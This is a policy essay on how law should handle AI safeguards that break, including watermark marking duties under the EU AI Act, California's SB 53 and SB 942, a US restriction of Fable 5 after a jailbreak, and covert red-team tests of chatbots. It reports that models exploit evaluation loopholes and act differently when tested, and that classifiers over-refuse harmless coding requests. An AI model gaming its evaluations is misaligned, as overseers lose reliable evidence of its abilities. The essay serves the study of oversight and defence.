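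Suppose a law requires a technique that has a 50% chance of breaking in any year, and officials replace it with a fresh one every two years. The chance of a break before the replacement is 75%. The expected time for which the law requires a broken technique is

2 − (1 − 2⁻²) / ln 2 ≈ 0.92 years

or 11 months out of every 24. If officials replace the technique only every five years, the figure is 3.6 years out of five.

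### Three designs

A rule can name a technique, set a level of resistance that the safeguard must show in a test, or require a process of testing, reporting and repair. These three kinds of rule have very different effects if, for example, a researcher publishes a cheap way to break the safeguard seven months after a product launches.

| The company must | After the break | How the rule can fail |
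|---|---|---|
| Use technique X | It still complies, and may not be free to switch | Lawmakers update the list too slowly |
| Show that a skilled team cannot break the safeguard in 300 hours | It no longer complies, once somebody retests | Nobody retests, or the testers are weak |
| Test regularly, report breaks and repair them within 14 days | It complies if it meets the deadline | The repairs are superficial or impossible |

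When a rule names a specific technique, an inspector can check for it in minutes, and a small company knows what to install. But the rule also gives every attacker the same target, and one discovery can defeat every compliant product at once.

A standard that sets a tested level of protection, such as FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, leaves the company free to change techniques. But the test result depends on who does the testing and whether the company can hide bad results. If a weak safeguard has a 30% chance of surviving any one team's test, a company that commissions five independent tests and submits only the best result has an 83% chance of passing (1 − 0.7⁵). The rule should therefore make companies register each test before it starts and hand over every result. The level also needs updating as AI tools make each hour of attack more productive.

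A process rule works best for handling breaks in a hosted model, because it is written on the expectation that they will happen. But a company can complete every step and still have a poor safeguard, unless the rule also sets a minimum result. With an open-weight model, the company cannot carry out the repair step at all.

### The EU's duty to mark AI content

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as AI-generated. According to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026), systems launched on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that date, while older systems had until 2 December. iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026) reported the December deadline when it arrived, so the duty now covers both groups. FEDIL's *AI Act update* puts the maximum fine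 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act requires the marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost and the state of the art, but it does not name a technique. If researchers break one watermark and a better one exists, the provider probably has to switch. The duty can still apply after every watermark in use has been broken, but less is then feasible, so a provider may comply with a mark that is easy to remove.

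The voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) fills in the details. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, have judged it adequate. On 18 November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in some other way, and national market surveillance authorities decide whether that is good enough.

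The code generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark in pictures, audio and video. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. A signatory may later use another technique if it can prove to the authorities that the alternative works at least as well. This puts the burden of proof on new techniques, even though all eight existing watermarking schemes in the record failed at least one outside removal test.

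Signatories must keep their marking and detection working under both ordinary alterations and deliberate attacks, as far as is "technically feasible". Under the detailed requirements, the marks have to withstand ordinary alterations, but providers only have to assess them against attacks. The list of ordinary alterations includes paraphrasing, and paraphrasing by a good language model removes most text watermarks. For text, a provider may therefore have to rely on the "technically feasible" qualification from the first day.

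Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, providers do the testing themselves, before launch and regularly afterwards. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and they may bring in outside experts but don't have to. If someone reports a well-founded shortcoming, the provider has to take "appropriate follow-up corrective actions", but the code sets no deadline for these and doesn't require the provider to announce the break. The code is reviewed at least every two years.

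The code's rules on detectors may help outside testing more. Signatories must give independent researchers free access to their detection tools with no limit on volume, although they may restrict text detectors to verified experts. With such access, Cao and colleagues would not have needed the Gemini app to test SynthID. But an attacker with access to a detector can check whether a removal attempt has worked, so the code also encourages limits on the rate of requests.

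When a broken watermark is replaced, the new detection tool still has to recognise the old mark, or years of marked pictures would become unidentifiable. But if attackers broke the old mark by learning to forge it, they can keep adding it to real photographs for as long as detectors accept it.

### The EU's code for general-purpose models

A separate EU code, published in July 2025, covers general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable ones, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. Signatories promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, and must take into account how they release the model. A developer who releases open weights therefore can't meet this promise by showing that the unmodified model refuses harmful requests.

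Under the code, developers set their own limit on acceptable risk, with a safety margin, and explain to the EU's AI Office why the model stays within that limit. The code doesn't specify how many hours or dollars of attack a safeguard must withstand. Developers must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. This is stricter than the marking code, which makes outside testing optional.

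A jailbreak does not by itself put the developer in breach. If it seriously undermines the case for the model's safety, the developer has to update its report to the AI Office. If the risk is no longer acceptable, the developer has to act, for instance by restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer also has to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, but a jailbreak that has not hurt anybody will usually not count as a serious incident.

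The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that somebody who downloads an open-weight model and changes it enough can become its legal provider. This rule is useful against a company that sells a model with the safeguards stripped out, but it is unlikely to affect an anonymous user who strips them out and uploads the result.

### California's two laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The framework must cover how the developer uses outside parties to assess its safeguards, but the law doesn't specify a test or a pass mark.

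SB 53 therefore doesn't depend on any safeguard staying unbroken. After a break, the developer has to do whatever its own framework promises. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The definition of such an incident centres on actual harm, such as deaths after a theft of model weights, and on models that deceive their developers. It doesn't cover a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that kept advertising a safeguard it knew to be broken might face a penalty of up to $1 million.

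California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942) resembles the EU's marking duty but doesn't cover text. It applies to generative systems with over a million monthly users, and a 2025 amendment set its start date at 2 August 2026. Providers must put a hidden disclosure in pictures, video and audio that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Without the feasibility condition, this requirement would come close to the strong watermark that Zhang and colleagues showed to be impossible under their two assumptions.

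SB 942 requires providers to offer a free detection tool and collect users' feedback on how well it works, but it does not require anyone to test the disclosure by attacking it. If a provider learns that a company licensing its system has removed the system's ability to add the disclosure, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. The law sets no comparable deadline when a third party publishes a tool that strips the disclosure from everyone's images.

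### When a government acted on a jailbreak

In 2026, the US government restricted Fable 5 after a reported bypass of its safeguards. The order took the model offline for 18 days and also covered Mythos 5, a more capable sister model. The Commerce Department used export controls, which set no standard for how robust a safeguard has to be. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern, and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. By the company's account, the technique amounted to asking the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws.

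The terms of the model's return were hardly clearer. The department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* described the technical fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The department's testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards first and called them "extraordinarily strong", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* shows that it was Anthropic that made that verdict public.

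A filter that blocks the reported attack is weak grounds for lifting a ban. In the Tensor Trust data, players' repairs often left variants of the original attack working. It would have been better to require that a new team fail to find another jailbreak of the same severity within a fixed number of hours.

That requires an agreed scale of severity, which did not exist in June. Anthropic is now developing its draft scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Quartz (2026) reported that the scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds and how widely, how easily it could be weaponised, and how easy it is to discover. Regulators could use such a scale, but they should be careful about adopting it unchanged, because it would grade the companies that are writing it.

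The government sometimes acted without waiting for a jailbreak. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

### Advice on open-weight models

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) make no policy recommendations in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but their findings limit what a rule for open weights can assume. They describe work on tamper-resistant safeguards as promising, but say these safeguards have so far been hard to make robust. They also think the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk, and consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open model to do harm.

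Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. This makes any rule that requires a model to pass a test less reliable. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In those cases, the decision to release already depended on the safeguards. Most risk management is still voluntary, though Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to require some practices by law.

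Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, from November 2026, goes further and sorts models into three zones. A model is green, and suitable for full release, if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even after someone has maliciously fine-tuned it. A yellow model should get only a restricted or staged release, for instance to vetted researchers or through a hosted service. The developer should suspend the release of a red model. If a model turns out to be red after release, others have to respond, such as the sites that host copies.

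The framework treats an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and nobody can monitor its use. It also recommends wider uncertainty in risk estimates for open models, because tests have often overstated how durable their safeguards are. Both recommendations fit the record. TAR's claimed resistance fell about tenfold in four months, and a regulator who had accepted the first figure could not have recalled the model.

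The zones are hard to apply because the framework sets their boundaries by overall judgement, with no numbers of its own for safeguards, and leaves much of that judgement to the developer. It also lets the boundaries depend on how well a society can withstand the harm, for example by screening DNA orders. But people in any country can download the weights, so a release that is tolerable in the best-prepared country may not be in others.

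### Who should have to prove what

Regulators have reason to put the burden of proof on whoever relies on a new safeguard, because most past defences failed once capable outsiders attacked them, and their developers' own tests gave little warning. The developer also knows far more about the safeguard than an official does. If the official has to prove that it is weak, the proof will usually be a successful attack, which may come after the release.

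Opponents answer that a burden nobody can meet amounts to a ban. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and argued in June that applying the government's standard to everyone would essentially stop new frontier releases. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the record supports its premise about jailbreak resistance. Requiring unbreakable watermarks would likewise rule out marks that work well enough on pictures nobody is trying to disguise.

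Strict rules can also make a safeguard worse for legitimate users. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Anthropic's admission that Fable 5's new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. A company that loses its product over one jailbreak, but faces no penalty for refusing harmless requests, will tend to refuse too many of them.

Testing costs favour large firms. At $200 an hour, 1,000 hours of attacks by specialists cost $200,000. That is 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that earns $1 billion and 20% for one that earns $1 million. The marking code reduces this problem by letting small companies use simplified procedures and rely on tests by whoever supplied their model or watermark. California's SB 53 exempts companies below a revenue threshold from its main duties. But a small developer can also release a dangerous open-weight model. Public money for testing, or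 shared safeguards that one body tests for everyone, would help small firms without lowering the standard.

Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed. The record of broken safeguards is a strong reason not to write a particular technique into law, but a much weaker reason to ban every product whose safeguard might break, because it doesn't show how much harm each break would do.

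What the rules require of a developer should therefore depend on what happens if the safeguard fails. If the model would be tolerable without it, a basic test and a duty to repair are probably enough. Otherwise, the developer should have to show that independent attackers with stated skills, access and time have failed to break the safeguard, and the approval should have an expiry date. This standard is demanding, but a company can meet it, unlike a requirement for perfect security.

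### Protecting the people who test

These rules all depend on people willing to attack safeguards, who risk being sued and losing their accounts. In 2024 a group led by Shayne Longpre proposed a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and a technical one to stop companies from closing their accounts. The same year, the US Copyright Office considered an exemption for this sort of research and recommended against it, reasoning that the obstacles came mostly from companies' control of their platforms and not from copyright law.

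The EU's code for general-purpose models includes both protections. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who meet certain conditions, such as not misusing personal data or endangering the public. Signatories can normally delay publication of a finding by at most 30 business days. Anthropic's bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks doesn't limit the delay. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, but it doesn't protect outside testers.

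One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. A rule can make this harder by requiring testers to register their accounts, use harmless substitutes for dangerous requests where possible, and report any success within days. But a company could then treat registered accounts differently from others.

Government testers can work with a company or without its knowledge. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says that the company gave both institutes direct access to its classifiers' scores, and that long collaboration uncovers more complex flaws than a single evaluation. Covert tests are better at showing what an ordinary customer can get. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a covert test by the US Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all refused the investigators'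 first requests for help with violence and sabotage, so all four would have passed a rule that checked only the first answer. But in under 12 hours per system, the investigators obtained information from each that the office judged viable for planning an attack.

### Reporting breaks

Both the EU's code for general-purpose models and SB 53 concentrate on reporting harm. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further for software by giving manufacturers 24 hours to warn the authorities about a flaw in their product that attackers are actively exploiting, even if no one has yet traced serious damage to it. A similar duty for AI safeguards would fill many of the gaps in the public record and let other developers check whether the same attack works on their models.

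A reporting duty should cover the first break of each kind above a set severity. FAR.AI found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in one test, many of them made from the same parts, so reporting every break would add little. Developers should also report how many serious tests failed to break the safeguard, so that the record isn't biased towards breaks.

Publishing a working attack method can also spread it, as the Tensor Trust data suggest. The developer could send the technical details confidentially to the authority and other affected companies. The authority could later publish the date, the effort required, the attacker's access and the result, but describe the method only in general terms.

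Companies will report less if each report becomes evidence in a lawsuit. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't punish anyone. The aviation regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reported them promptly. An AI regulator could protect the report itself in a similar way and still penalise a company that left the flaw unrepaired. There may be no way to repair the flaw in an open-weight model, but with a prompt report, hosting sites and defenders would know when to stop relying on the safeguard.
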